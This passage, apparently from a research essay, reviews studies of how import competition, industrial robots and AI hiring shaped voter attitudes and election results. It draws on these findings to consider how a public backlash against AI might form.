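Mansfield and Mutz then asked whether trade had helped or hurt the US economy, on a five-point scale. The answers predicted trade attitudes far better than anything about the respondent's job. People who thought trade had helped the economy a lot were about twice as likely to support it consistently as people who were unsure. Adding this one question raised the share of the variation in attitudes that the researchers could explain from 6% to 24% in 2004, and from 6% to 44% in 2007.

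The 2007 figure probably overstates the effect, because one of that year's attitude questions asked whether globalisation was good or bad for the United States, which is nearly the same as asking whether trade has helped the US economy. The 2004 survey is more reliable because its attitude questions did not overlap in this way, and it still shows a strong association.

People's beliefs about how trade affected their own families mattered too, even though their personal circumstances, as Mansfield and Mutz measured them, did not. People may misjudge how trade affects them, or the measures may have missed some of its effects. Most respondents said trade had made no difference to their family's finances. Those who thought it had helped a lot were about 90% more likely to support trade consistently than those who were unsure. When the researchers considered beliefs about family and country together,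 those about the country had the larger effect, clearly so in 2007.

Unions may be one source of such beliefs. In 2004, union households were about 35% more likely to oppose trade, although most union members in the surveys worked in fields that imports do not threaten, such as teaching. Mansfield and Mutz concluded that unions had probably persuaded their members. The association did not appear in 2007, so this explanation rests on one survey. If it is right, unions could also spread opposition to AI among workers whom AI does not threaten.

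### Attitudes to out-groups

The 2007 survey also covered attitudes not directly connected with economics. Mansfield and Mutz asked how involved the United States should be in world affairs. They also asked people to rate their own racial or ethnic group and two others on qualities such as hard work and trustworthiness, and measured ethnocentrism by how much higher people rated their own group.

Support for trade was almost 20% lower among the most isolationist respondents than among the most internationalist, and about 12% lower among the most ethnocentric than among the least. Once Mansfield and Mutz controlled for these attitudes, education had no significant effect. They concluded that educated people favour trade mainly because they are more at ease with foreigners and other groups, and much less because they have marketable skills. Taking an economics class, or knowing that economists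 favour free trade, was associated with an increase in support of only 2% to 3%.

This part of the finding may not carry over to AI. Opponents of trade can direct their hostility at foreigners, but the best-known AI products in the United States come from American companies, so opposition to AI may lack one source of support that opposition to trade has had. Some people may resent technology executives as outsiders of another kind, but that is a different attitude, and the trade surveys don't show how strong it would be.

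### National beliefs or group interests?

Fordham and Kleinberg (2012), in *How Can Economic Interests Influence Support for Free Trade?*, reanalyzed Mansfield and Mutz's data and raised two objections. The first is that the original analysis used one attitude to predict another. Someone who already dislikes trade will readily agree that it has hurt the economy, and the data cannot show which opinion came first.

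Mansfield and Mutz anticipated this. They cited earlier research in which news coverage changed people's opinions of the national economy but had no direct effect on their policy preferences, which suggests that the opinions of the economy come first. They also cited surveys that followed the same people over time, in which changes in judgements about the country accompanied changes in political preferences. That evidence mostly concerns unemployment and the economy in general, so it makes their ordering plausible for trade but doesn't establish it.

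The other objection is that most studies define self-interest too narrowly. People belong to groups whose fortunes affect their own, and they learn about the economy from other members. A worker in a car town may hear from colleagues, neighbours and the local paper that imports are ruining the country. When she tells an interviewer that trade hurts America, researchers will classify her answer as a judgement about the country, although it began with the interests of people like her. Fordham and Kleinberg argue that economic interests may shape attitudes to trade indirectly in this way.

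Some of Mansfield and Mutz's figures are consistent with this. In 2007, college graduates scored 0.28 points higher than people with no education beyond high school on a four-point scale of support for trade. Among people with the same opinion of trade's effect on the country, the gap was only 0.16, and the gap between men and women shrank from 0.10 to about 0.04. Beliefs about the nation therefore account for much of the difference between these groups. Those beliefs may not come from economic interests, since the groups also differ in outlook and in what they read. The industry measures did not predict support for trade even before Mansfield and Mutz controlled for national beliefs, so if economic interests matter, they are broader than the state of one's own industry.

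Kramer had foreseen this difficulty. He warned that if researchers define "the country" as only a person's fellow workers, the distinction between self-interested and sociotropic voting becomes almost impossible to test, because nearly every policy that helps one person helps others like her. Fordham and Kleinberg instead broadened the definition of self-interest, which leads to the same problem.

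Ignorance could also explain why self-interest looks weak. *Why Don't Trade Preferences Reflect Economic Self-Interest?* (2017) reports that most voters do not understand the economic consequences of protectionism. In its experiments, telling people who gains and who loses from trade barriers made them more likely to prefer policies that served their own interests, but also more sensitive to the interests of others.

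Something similar could happen with AI. A worker who doesn't know whether AI will replace her or raise her pay has little to base an opinion on except her view of the country. As the effects on particular jobs become clearer, self-interest may predict attitudes better than it does now. Mansfield and Mutz noted that the rare policies on which self-interest predicts opinion tend to be simple and have obvious personal effects. Smokers, for example, oppose smoking restrictions. A rule against replacing clerks with software would have an equally obvious effect on clerks.

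The pattern may not hold in every country, either. *Economic Self-Interest, Information, and Trade Policy Preferences*, which reports an experiment in Tunisia, found that attitudes to trade most closely followed people's own economic interests, and found little sign that beliefs about the national economy mattered. The American results are probably still the better guide here, because most of the research on such beliefs and nearly all of the frontier AI that a backlash might restrict come from rich countries.

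### Trade attitudes through a recession

Mansfield, Mutz and Brackbill (2016), in *Effects of the Great Recession on American Attitudes Toward Trade*, surveyed 1,844 members of the American workforce in the summer of 2007, a few months before the recession began, and interviewed 923 of them again in the summer of 2009, just after it ended. Unemployment nearly doubled between the two surveys.

Support for trade fell even though few Americans blamed trade for the recession. In a January 2008 poll that asked who or what would deserve the blame if a recession came, under 5% named trade, while President Bush and risky mortgage lenders headed the list. Workers who lost jobs in industries that compete with imports became more hostile to trade, consistent with self-interest, but rising unemployment did not affect most people's views. Growing isolationism and ethnocentrism explained more of the change.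 The most important factor was a growing fear that trade would harm people in the future, even if it had not harmed them so far.

Mansfield and colleagues suggested that a recession makes people generally anxious, and that anxious people want protection even from things that did not cause the recession. If that is right, an ordinary recession could strengthen opposition to AI whether or not AI had put anyone out of work. The effect might be stronger for AI than it was for trade, because so many people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

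The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Everyone in the survey lived through the same recession, so there was no comparison group, and a presidential election took place between the two interviews. Half of the original respondents did not take part in the second interview. The fear that mattered most was also partly personal, because people worried about what trade might do to them later, which a question about their current finances would not measure.

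### How far national beliefs can forecast demands on AI

If attitudes to AI work like attitudes to trade, Americans who think AI harms the national economy will be more likely to favour restricting it, even if they feel their own jobs are safe. The trade surveys support this well. However, they do not show how much support for restrictions would grow if more people came to hold that belief, which is necessary for forecasting a backlash.

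In a made-up example, 60% of people who think AI harms the economy want strict limits on it, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the share who think AI is harmful rises from 45% to 65%, a simple forecast would show support for limits rising from 38% to 46%. But half of the 40-point gap might exist because people who already dislike AI, or the president who promotes it, say yes to both questions. The same change in belief would then add only 4 points of support instead of 8. Surveys taken at a single time cannot show which forecast is right.

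Party loyalty could also make the belief unstable. In the survey of Americans and Canadians about AI, expectations of who would win and lose already followed party lines. If some Democrats are gloomy about AI because a Republican is president, they could become less gloomy under a Democrat who supported the industry just as much, and Republicans could become gloomier. Opposition that switches parties when the presidency does is less likely to produce a lasting law than opposition shared by both parties' voters.

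Mansfield and Mutz think the main sources of people's beliefs about the national economy are media coverage and what they hear about local conditions, and that personal experience contributes little. Reports of layoffs could therefore spread the belief that AI is destroying jobs well before the unemployment rate rises. The belief could also fade once coverage declines, unless by then people have seen job losses in their own towns.

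## Regions hit by import competition

AI has not yet eliminated jobs on the scale that many Americans expect, but voters in rich countries have lived through a large loss of jobs before. From the 1990s to about 2010, Chinese exports grew rapidly and factories elsewhere cut jobs, an episode economists call the China shock. Some towns lost many more jobs than others, so researchers can compare how they voted afterwards.

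### A furniture town and an aircraft town

Suppose two American towns each have 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them in factories. One town makes furniture and the other makes aircraft parts. Over ten years, Chinese producers take an extra 10% of the American furniture market, but only an extra 1% of the market for aircraft parts. Economists estimate each town's exposure from the jobs it had before the imports arrived:

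exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the town's jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of that industry's market)

The furniture town's exposure is 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, and the aircraft town's is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 points. Hospitals, schools and shops add nothing because they do not compete with Chinese goods. This is a shift-share design, in which the shares are each industry's share of the town's jobs and the shifts are the national changes in each industry. If the Republican vote then rises by 5 points in the furniture town and 3.2 points in the aircraft town, the increases differ by 1.8 points, the same as the difference in exposure. The estimated effect is therefore one point of the vote per point of exposure.

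Actual import figures differ just as sharply by industry. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) calculated that China's share of western European imports of furniture, toys and similar goods rose from 5% in 1989 to 21% in 2006. For transport equipment, which includes aircraft, the share stayed below 1%.

Researchers assume that without Chinese imports, votes in the two towns would have changed by the same amount, apart from differences they can measure and allow for. That would be false if, for example, most furniture towns were in the rural South and the rural South was turning Republican for other reasons. Researchers therefore compare places in the same part of the country with similar populations and shares of factory jobs.

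Changes in American demand can also hide the harm done by imports. A housing boom, for example, raises sales of both Chinese and American sofas, so imports and employment may rise together. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of American import growth that came from China's increasing competitiveness.

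Even when the assumption holds, the method measures only differences between towns. In the example, 3 points of the Republican gain are common to both towns, so the method does not attribute them to imports. But some of those points might come from people in both towns who thought Chinese imports were ruining the country. Kramer's objection to surveys also applies to comparisons of places, which cannot show how people reacted to an economy they all share.

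### What happened to American votes

Autor and colleagues used this design to study American elections from 2000 to 2016. They compared a county more exposed to import competition than three-quarters of counties with one more exposed than only a quarter. The more exposed county moved about 0.9 points further towards the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2008, and about 1 point further between 2000 and 2016. The uncertainty range for each estimate runs from about zero to two points.

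The same researchers calculated in a related note that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and with them the presidency. The calculation assumes that imports affected the result only through these local differences and that everything else about the campaign stayed the same.

The effect on who won seats in Congress was larger. Between 2002 and 2010, a more exposed district became about 12 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican than a less exposed one, although the party's share of the vote hardly changed. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts, and Democrats in districts where extra votes won no seats. The effect was absent in the elections of 2004, 2006 and 2008. It appeared in 2010, when China's fastest export growth was nearly over, and lasted through 2016. A forecaster looking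 for a political reaction in the first few years would have concluded that there wasn't one.

Exposure to import competition also moved politics in more than one direction. Across all districts, conservative Republicans gained the most and moderate Democrats lost the most. But in counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, exposure helped liberal Democrats instead, again at the expense of moderates. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and they describe their evidence overall as "strong though not definitive". They also report that Che and colleagues, who used a different measure of exposure and the elections of 1992 to 2008, found that trade with China hurt Republican presidential candidates.

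Votes in Congress are closer to policy. Feigenbaum and Hall (Hall also writes Free Systems) found that legislators from districts with more import competition were more likely to support protectionist trade bills. According to Autor and colleagues, this increase in support was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. So the demand for protection came from both parties' districts, even though the Republicans gained most of the seats and had officially favoured free trade since the 1950s.

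### Nationalism in western Europe

Colantone and Stanig's 2018 article covers 76 parliamentary elections in fifteen countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured a region's exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker, again using its earlier mix of industries. Between 2001 and 2006, imports per worker grew by €443 in the median region and by more than €1,600 in the most exposed tenth of regions. They scored each party's manifesto for nationalism and weighted the scores by the parties' votes in each district.

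Colantone and Stanig found that districts in regions more exposed to import competition moved towards nationalist parties and towards the right, and that radical-right parties gained a "non-negligible" share of the vote. They compared districts within the same election, so the effect excludes any nationalist mood that affected a whole country equally. Autor and colleagues cite a companion study in which Colantone and Stanig found that British regions more exposed to trade with China voted more strongly to leave the European Union in the Brexit referendum.

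Colantone and Stanig argue that workers who lose from trade have stopped believing that governments will compensate them, because capital can move to countries with low taxes and governments struggle to fund the compensation. Instead of voting for the left, which offers more generous benefits, these workers turn to protection, which radical-right parties offer along with nationalism and tax cuts. The argument could also apply to AI. If people doubt that governments will ever tax AI's profits to support those it replaces, they have more reason to demand limits on AI.

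The election results support this argument only indirectly. Many manifestos do not mention trade policy, and people may also vote for a radical-right party because of its positions on immigration, crime and Europe. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a rise in the party's vote how many of its new supporters wanted tariffs.

### Neighbours who kept their jobs

Colantone and Stanig also examined individual voters, using the European Social Survey. They found that exposure had much the same effect across occupations, including on service and public-sector workers, whose jobs do not compete with Chinese goods. Their column *Globalisation and economic nationalism* describes communities as voting alike whether or not their members work in the affected industries. Colantone and Stanig take this as evidence of sociotropic voting.

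However, they use "sociotropic" to mean that voters respond to conditions in their region, and their design cannot detect a response to conditions in the whole country. Self-interest is also hard to rule out. When a furniture factory closes, nearby cafés lose customers, schools lose tax revenue and houses lose value. Autor and colleagues cite earlier research that found lower tax revenues and house prices in exposed areas. A teacher, whose job faces no import competition, could therefore still be voting on her own finances. The European result shows only that people react to more than the threat to their own industry.

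Bisbee and Rosendorff (2024), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, point out that exposed districts clearly vote for protectionist and anti-immigrant politicians, yet researchers have struggled to find a link between exposure and attitudes in surveys of individuals. Mansfield and Mutz found that a person's industry barely predicted their view of trade. A community-wide response would help explain this. If furniture workers and teachers in the same town all shift 5 points against trade, a survey that compares the two groups will find no difference. Hays, Lim and Spoon similarly write that people harmed by globalisation are no more likely than others to support closing the economy, but people in exposed regions are, because economic change provokes a widespread response.

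Bisbee and Rosendorff instead blame the crude measures of exposure in earlier surveys. They argue that a worker becomes anxious when both her industry faces imports and she would find it hard to get another job. They call this difficulty immobility, and measured it by comparing the tasks in her occupation with those in other jobs. The measure gives more weight to common jobs and to the moves between states and industries that workers make most often.

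One paper gives the example of Jill, a fence installer in Pennsylvania. On its scale of distance between jobs, hers is 0.22 from a steelworker's and 0.85 from a software engineer's. If most of the jobs within her reach are as similar to hers as the steelworker's, she has less reason to worry about losing her own.

Bisbee and Rosendorff applied this measure to American surveys from 1993 to 2018. Workers in industries that compete with Chinese imports were about 3% less likely to support NAFTA, but among the least mobile workers the gap was about 10 percentage points. The least mobile workers in exposed industries were also more hostile to immigrants. The results were weaker when measures of local conditions replaced the industry measure, so they concluded that these attitudes are egotropic, meaning based on workers' own economic circumstances, at least where occupation makes the difference.

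This is good evidence that self-interest matters more than earlier surveys suggested, but it does not refute Colantone and Stanig. Bisbee and Rosendorff's method assumes that a factory closure has no effect on the opinions of people in nearby jobs, so it cannot measure how the teachers reacted. They also interviewed each person only once. Older and less educated workers may be more likely to stay in declining industries and may already have disliked trade, although the researchers controlled for age and education.

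In the same study, immobile workers in exposed industries had a worse opinion of NAFTA but showed little sign of being more likely to say that trade takes away jobs. Their personal risk seems to have affected their view of the policy without changing their view of trade's effect on national employment.

### A large survey that finds almost nothing

In *People not Places*, Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025) looked for evidence that whole communities react together, using 641,955 responses from 2006 to 2023 to the Cooperative Election Study, an annual American survey. They combined about 300 questions into scales for opinion on trade, immigration, international cooperation and the military. They compared these with conditions in each person's county or postcode, including growth in Chinese imports, lost factory jobs, unemployment, house prices and the number of foreign-born residents.

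Most of the associations were close to zero, and nearly all of those with import exposure were too small to matter by the researchers' own standard. People from counties that had many factory jobs in 1990 were somewhat less favourable to immigration, but this may be because those counties are more rural. Party, ideology and attitudes to race and gender divided people far more, especially on immigration. Ansolabehere and Aviña concluded that politicians had polarised opinion on globalisation, but that the public had not generally turned against it.

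Ansolabehere also helped develop the theory of local judgement, which makes the result more striking. But the result does not necessarily contradict the election studies, because an effect large enough to decide an election can be tiny by survey research standards. In a close two-party race, individual votes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. The one-point shift that Autor and colleagues found in presidential elections is therefore about 0.02 standard deviations, and Ansolabehere and Aviña treat anything below 0.05 as negligible.

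People can also change their votes without changing their opinions. Someone who has always disliked trade deals may start to vote on the issue after the local factory closes. The issue would become more salient to her, but her survey answers would stay the same. Turnout rose by about 2.6 points more in the more exposed districts that Autor and colleagues studied, so some of the effect may have come from people who would otherwise not have voted.

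The survey analysis adjusted for the year of each survey but not for other differences between places, and the trade questions changed from year to year. Still, with more than 600,000 responses, a large turn against trade in the damaged areas should have been visible. The election studies are therefore better evidence of a small shift in votes than of a large shift in beliefs.

### Tariffs that brought votes without jobs

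In 2018 and 2019, the Trump administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21%, with the stated aim of bringing back manufacturing. China raised its tariffs on American goods from 8% to 21.8%. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) studied how the trade war affected the places the American tariffs were supposed to help. They used a shift-share design, in which the shares were each area's jobs in 2012 and the shifts were the tariff changes in each industry.

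By the end of 2023, the American tariffs had raised the employment rate in the average area by an estimated 0.07 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There were no detectable gains in manufacturing either. Sales in protected industries rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and spending on machinery grew considerably more than payrolls. Foreign retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming areas, but the effect faded.

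The political results were different. In October 2019, people in areas with more protected industries were slightly more likely to support the tariffs, even after accounting for how their area voted in 2016. Between 2018 and 2023, at the average level of exposure, the tariffs raised the share of people calling themselves Republicans by about 1 percentage point, while foreign retaliation lowered it by about 0.7 points. Protected areas also moved towards Trump in the 2020 and 2024 elections. The gains were greatest in the places that Chinese imports had hurt most in the 2000s, although employment there did no better than elsewhere.

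Other studies have mixed results. Some found that retaliation hurt the Republicans badly in the 2018 congressional elections, and one study of 2020 found that it cancelled most of the gain from the tariffs. Results over the longer period to 2024 are more favourable to the party, but the net shifts are small.

Voters could have rewarded tariffs that did not bring jobs for several reasons. Autor and colleagues checked whether voters wrongly thought the tariffs had made them better off, and found that people in the affected areas did not report better income growth.

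Voters may instead have wanted to support the side that stood up for people like them. In an earlier version of the paper, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) described the pattern as consistent with "expressive" politics, in which people vote to show what they stand for. This fits the fact that the gains were concentrated in areas the China shock had damaged. Autor and colleagues also cite research showing that after NAFTA, less educated voters in regions exposed to trade with Mexico moved away from the Democrats, apparently because they felt the party had abandoned them. Group loyalty is probably the best explanation on present evidence, though the researchers infer it from where votes changed, not from asking voters their reasons.

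Concern for the country could also have played a part. Half of Americans supported the tariffs on China in 2019, far more than worked in protected industries. But a worry that everyone shared equally would not explain why protected areas moved further than others. National concern could explain that difference only if local experience shaped people's view of the country, as the theory of local judgement suggests.

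Voters may also have expected the jobs to come later, since factories take years to build. And they could not see how many jobs their towns would have lost without the tariff. Patience is a less convincing explanation for 2024, five years later, but the survey did not regularly include questions about tariffs, so nobody can track whether voters stayed hopeful.

### What carries over to AI

The European evidence suggests that AI will affect the votes of more people than it puts out of work. In a town where an insurer replaces its clerks with software, nurses and shopkeepers might shift politically about as much as the clerks. The American results suggest that the shift might be small, perhaps one percentage point of the vote between heavily and lightly exposed places, and that it might take most of a decade to appear.

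The tariffs show that a policy can help the party that adopts it without helping the workers it is meant to protect. A party could likewise gain votes by confronting AI companies even if its restrictions saved no jobs. The tariffs still reduced imports from the countries they targeted, and other countries made up only a small part of the difference. Limits on data centres or on training new models could similarly slow frontier AI development, do nothing for clerks and remain popular. But if voters mainly reward a politician for taking their side, a well-publicised fine might win as many votes as a limit on training and barely affect the industry.

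None of these studies can show whether a nationwide fear about AI would change votes, because the shift-share design compares places with one another and removes any effect they all share. The polls suggest that this shared fear is the most important part of the public's reaction to AI, so a comparison of towns could miss most of a large national backlash.

Job losses from AI may be spread more evenly than those from trade. Autor and colleagues note that Chinese imports fell mainly on factory towns, whereas technological change has also affected professionals in wealthy cities. Most towns have some clerks, accountants and customer-service staff. If one worker in ten did such work everywhere, and AI threatened them all equally, every town would have the same exposure score. No town would lose the employer it was built around, and few members of Congress would represent a district that AI had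 visibly ruined, but far more voters would know somebody who had lost a job to it. Evidence from the China shock can't show which of these effects would matter more, because its losses were so concentrated.

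## Workers and regions exposed to robots and to AI

Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI than imports are, because a machine takes over the work and the firm usually stays where it is. Researchers have studied the political effects of robots with the same shift-share method they used for Chinese imports, and some have also estimated each worker's exposure. Robots seem to have changed how people voted, but those votes were seldom directed against robots.

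### Robots and the vote for Trump

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 American counties. They estimated how many robots per thousand workers each local labour market had added between 2011 and 2015, using its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry installed nationally.

A county more exposed to robots than three-quarters of counties moved 1.3 points further towards Trump than one more exposed than only a quarter. The gap shrank to about 0.4 points when the researchers controlled for Chinese imports, the state each county is in, and other differences such as education and unemployment. Their preferred estimate is about 0.9 points, close to what Autor and colleagues found for Chinese imports. It is based on the industries each area had in 1980, which recent local events cannot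 have affected. A further check, using robots installed in ten European countries, was too imprecise to be useful with the same controls.

Frey and colleagues also calculated that if exposure to robots had barely grown before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency. That result is fragile because she wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote in their calculation, and without that state she would have had 258 electoral votes, 12 short of a majority. With their smaller estimate of 0.4 points, she would have gained only Michigan.

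The researchers note that Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign. They suggest that his promise to bring back mining and factory jobs implied a promise to restrict automation, but concede that few voters will have noticed. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey that they cite, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, though no major candidate had offered such limits.

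### Exposed workers in western Europe

A person's exposure to robots is hard to measure because robots may already have changed which job they hold. If a robot replaces a welder and he becomes a delivery driver, a researcher who looks up his current job will conclude that he has little exposure to robots, even though he lost his welding job to one.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this by asking which jobs people like him would have held before robots spread. Their measure works roughly like this:

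exposure = (sum over occupations of chance of working in it × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in that country and year

Suppose men in the welder's region with his background had a 30% chance of doing work that scores 0.9 for ease of automation and a 70% chance of doing work that scores 0.2. The part in brackets is then 0.27 + 0.14, or 0.41. For a graduate with a 5% chance of doing the easily automated work, it is about 0.24. The welder's score does not depend on his current job.

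The study covers 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. According to a summary by Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th percentile. That is a large gap, since average support for those parties was about 5%.

The effect remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. However, the score depends on personal characteristics that also predict radical-right voting. If these parties gained support among less educated men in factory regions for some other reason while robots were spreading, part of the gap would be unrelated to robots.

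Robots seem to affect voters differently from imports, which bears on whether people vote on their own situation or on the state of the country. Colantone and Stanig found that imports moved whole communities alike, whereas robots seem to divide them. Anelli and colleagues found clear signs of economic distress when they compared individuals, but comparisons between regions hid it, because robots create winners and losers in the same place. A firm that installs robots is often growing, so its engineers may do well while its assembly workers lose out. The pattern looks more like people voting on their own prospects than sharing a reaction to the local economy. If AI works the same way, researchers who compare towns will miss much of its effect.

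In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected that the decline of trade unions was part of the reason exposure to robots helped the radical right. He said his team was collecting data on union membership to find out. If he is right, the political response to AI may depend on whether office workers have organisations that can steer their grievances away from the radical right.

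### Workers who stay and workers who leave

Losing a job and fearing its loss seem to have different political effects. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied routine workers, such as bookkeepers and machine operators, whose tasks follow set rules. He argues that support for right-wing populists comes from a sense of relative decline, not from poverty.

Kurer's evidence includes surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In an earlier summary of the work, he reported that people who remained in shrinking routine occupations became more receptive to identity politics, and so to conservative and right-wing populist parties. People who lost routine jobs made economic demands instead, and their support for those parties faded.

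*The "Losers of Automation"*, which uses the European Social Survey, found that as their risk of automation rose, people who were just coping on their income became more likely to vote for the radical right and less likely to vote for the main right-wing parties. In a summary, the Institute for the Future of Work adds that people already in hardship were more apathetic about politics, but cautions that researchers have trouble measuring how much risk people think they face.

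The political reaction to AI could therefore come before the layoffs. A clerk may still have her job but see that her employer no longer replaces colleagues who retire. The unemployment figures do not include her, so a forecast based on one lost point of the vote per point of unemployment leaves her out. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may do little to win back voters like her. Unemployment benefit does not help someone who still has a job and worries about her position in ten years, so she may prefer a limit on automation.

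### Workers whom technology helped

Most workers whose industries adopted new technology were not made worse off by it, and their votes also affect the political response. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll combined British surveys that followed the same people over many years with figures for each industry's investment in computers, software and communications equipment between 1997 and 2017. They compared each person with the same person in earlier years, so fixed differences between, say, a banker and a cleaner could not produce the results.

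Workers with medium or high levels of education gained from digital investment. As their industries invested more, they became more likely to vote, to vote Conservative and to support whichever party was in power. Gallego and colleagues also found some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists, but more workers gained than lost. They conclude that the ordinary workers who gained help to stabilise politics.

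The data exclude people whom technology pushed out of the labour market for good, so the balance of winners and losers is probably less favourable than it looks. The workers need not have thought about technology. Someone whose pay rises because new software makes her more productive may feel satisfied and reward the government. British party manifestos barely mentioned the subject during those years.

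An opponent of AI would need to win over voters whom AI has hurt without provoking those it has helped. The main uncertainty is whether AI will benefit educated workers as much as office computers did.

### Blame that falls on trade and immigration

In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, workers in occupations that computers could more easily take over were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose new free trade agreements. The pattern held among people with similar education, income, party loyalty and attitudes to other ethnic groups. It also held among people such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face almost no foreign competition, so imports are unlikely to explain their opposition to trade agreements.

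The survey also asked for the country's most important problem. Of 3,650 answers, three mentioned automation or technology.

The evidence of misplaced blame is indirect, because the survey didn't ask people what had made their jobs insecure. Trump was attacking trade and immigration that year, and workers in vulnerable occupations may have liked him for other reasons and adopted his views. People are more likely to blame technology when pollsters ask about causes. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were able to work but had no job. Thirty-five per cent said one reason was that technology had replaced jobs, and 32% said one reason was that jobs had gone overseas. People can evidently recognise the role of technology when it appears on a list, and still not think of it when asked about politics.

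Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, describe two cases that drew very different reactions. In April 2021 the grocery chain Kroger opened a plant in Monroe, Ohio, where more than a thousand robots pack deliveries. The president of the grocery workers' union complained, but Ohio's politicians did not take up the issue. The furnace maker Carrier's plan to move work abroad from Indianapolis became a focus of Trump's 2016 campaign.

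To see whether ordinary voters draw the same distinction, the researchers combined American election surveys from 1996 to 2016 with layoff figures for each respondent's county. They counted people as populist if, for example, they thought that officials did not care about them or that a few big interests ran the government. As local layoffs rose, these attitudes grew stronger among white workers in jobs that firms could easily send abroad and weaker among white workers in jobs that machines could easily do. Nonwhite workers showed no such difference.

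The layoff figures do not include causes, so some of the workers in easily automated jobs may have been reacting to a local factory that closed for reasons unrelated to automation. The researchers' explanation is that offshoring benefits foreign workers, whom voters regard as outsiders, and that members of a historically dominant group resent losing ground to them, whereas voters do not see robots as a rival group. If so, foreign rivalry could work against limits on AI, because a politician can argue that restricting American companies would let China take the lead.

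### Staying at home

Some people react to automation by not voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, studied turnout in American federal elections between 2000 and 2016, measuring each area's exposure to robots and Chinese imports. Robots and imports reduced household incomes by similar amounts, so they should have had similar effects on turnout if lost income alone decided whether people vote.

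Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, turnout in presidential elections fell by about one percentage point. The typical growth in robots over eight years kept an estimated one million people from voting. Chinese imports had no effect on turnout in presidential elections and raised it in elections for the House of Representatives. A survey of more than 12,000 people showed that the fall in turnout was concentrated among those whose jobs were most at risk from automation.

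To find out why, the researchers ran an online experiment in which people read about layoffs caused by automation or by imports. Participants thought both equally important, but considered those caused by automation more inevitable and thought the federal government less able to respond to them. Someone who believes this has less reason to vote over the issue. The participants were judging a scenario, so the experiment shows a belief that could keep people from voting, but doesn't prove that it kept the missing million from voting.

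This explanation fits an earlier paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, *We Were The Robots* (2019), which found that exposure to robots made Europeans less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. It also fits the Swedish evidence that voters punished their government less for income lost in a worldwide recession than they rewarded it for a tax cut.

Campaigns may have contributed to the fall in turnout. Chugunova and colleagues found that areas exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper political advertisements, which were more likely to blame unemployment on trade and less likely to discuss social security. Parties thus gave people who had lost work to machines little reason to think that politics could help them. However, the fall in turnout remained after the researchers controlled for the intensity of campaigning.

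Abstention can also look like a change of opinion in election results. Suppose 100 people in a town vote and split evenly between the two parties. If two Democratic voters who have lost work to robots stay home at the next election and everyone else votes as before, the Republican share rises from 50% to about 51% (50 of 98 votes). Frey and colleagues measured vote shares, so some of the shift they found towards Trump may have come from people who stayed home.

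Political backlash against AI may depend heavily on whether people think a government could restrain the technology. If they think AI is unstoppable, even widespread job losses could lower voter turnout without creating demand for restrictions. A single visible restriction, such as a cancelled data centre, might change that belief more than further bad news about jobs would.

### AI hiring and the 2024 election

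Few studies have yet linked AI itself to election results. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, examined 2,715 American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They used online job advertisements to measure how often employers in each county asked for AI skills. For each occupation, they calculated the rise in the share of advertisements asking for these skills and weighted it by the occupation's share of the county's jobs in about 2009.

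Suppose a fifth of a county's workers are in office jobs, and the share of advertisements for such jobs that mention AI skills rises from 1% to 1.5%. This adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points, to the county's score. An increase of that size, about one standard deviation, was associated with 3.4 more percentage points for the Democratic candidate. The Democrats' national share fell between the two elections, so in many of these counties the party's share will have fallen less than elsewhere rather than risen.

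Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is economic voting, in which AI hiring improved the local economy and voters rewarded the president's party. In survey data, moderates and independents in counties with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed, thought better of the economy and were more likely to approve of President Biden. The second is that the county's population changed. In places that already voted Democratic, AI hiring was associated with a growing share of university graduates, who lean towards the Democrats, so a county's vote could shift without anyone changing their mind.

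The estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that roughly one more AI advertisement in every thousand had more than three times the effect on the vote that Autor and colleagues found for a large difference in exposure to Chinese imports. In checks for other causes, the pattern was absent between 2016 and 2020, before most firms had adopted AI, and it remained with controls for robots, imports and the pandemic. But the change in AI advertisements comes from the county's own employers, not from national or foreign changes as in the usual shift-share design, so local conditions can affect the score. A county with an expanding university would probably post more AI jobs and might also move towards the Democrats for unrelated reasons.

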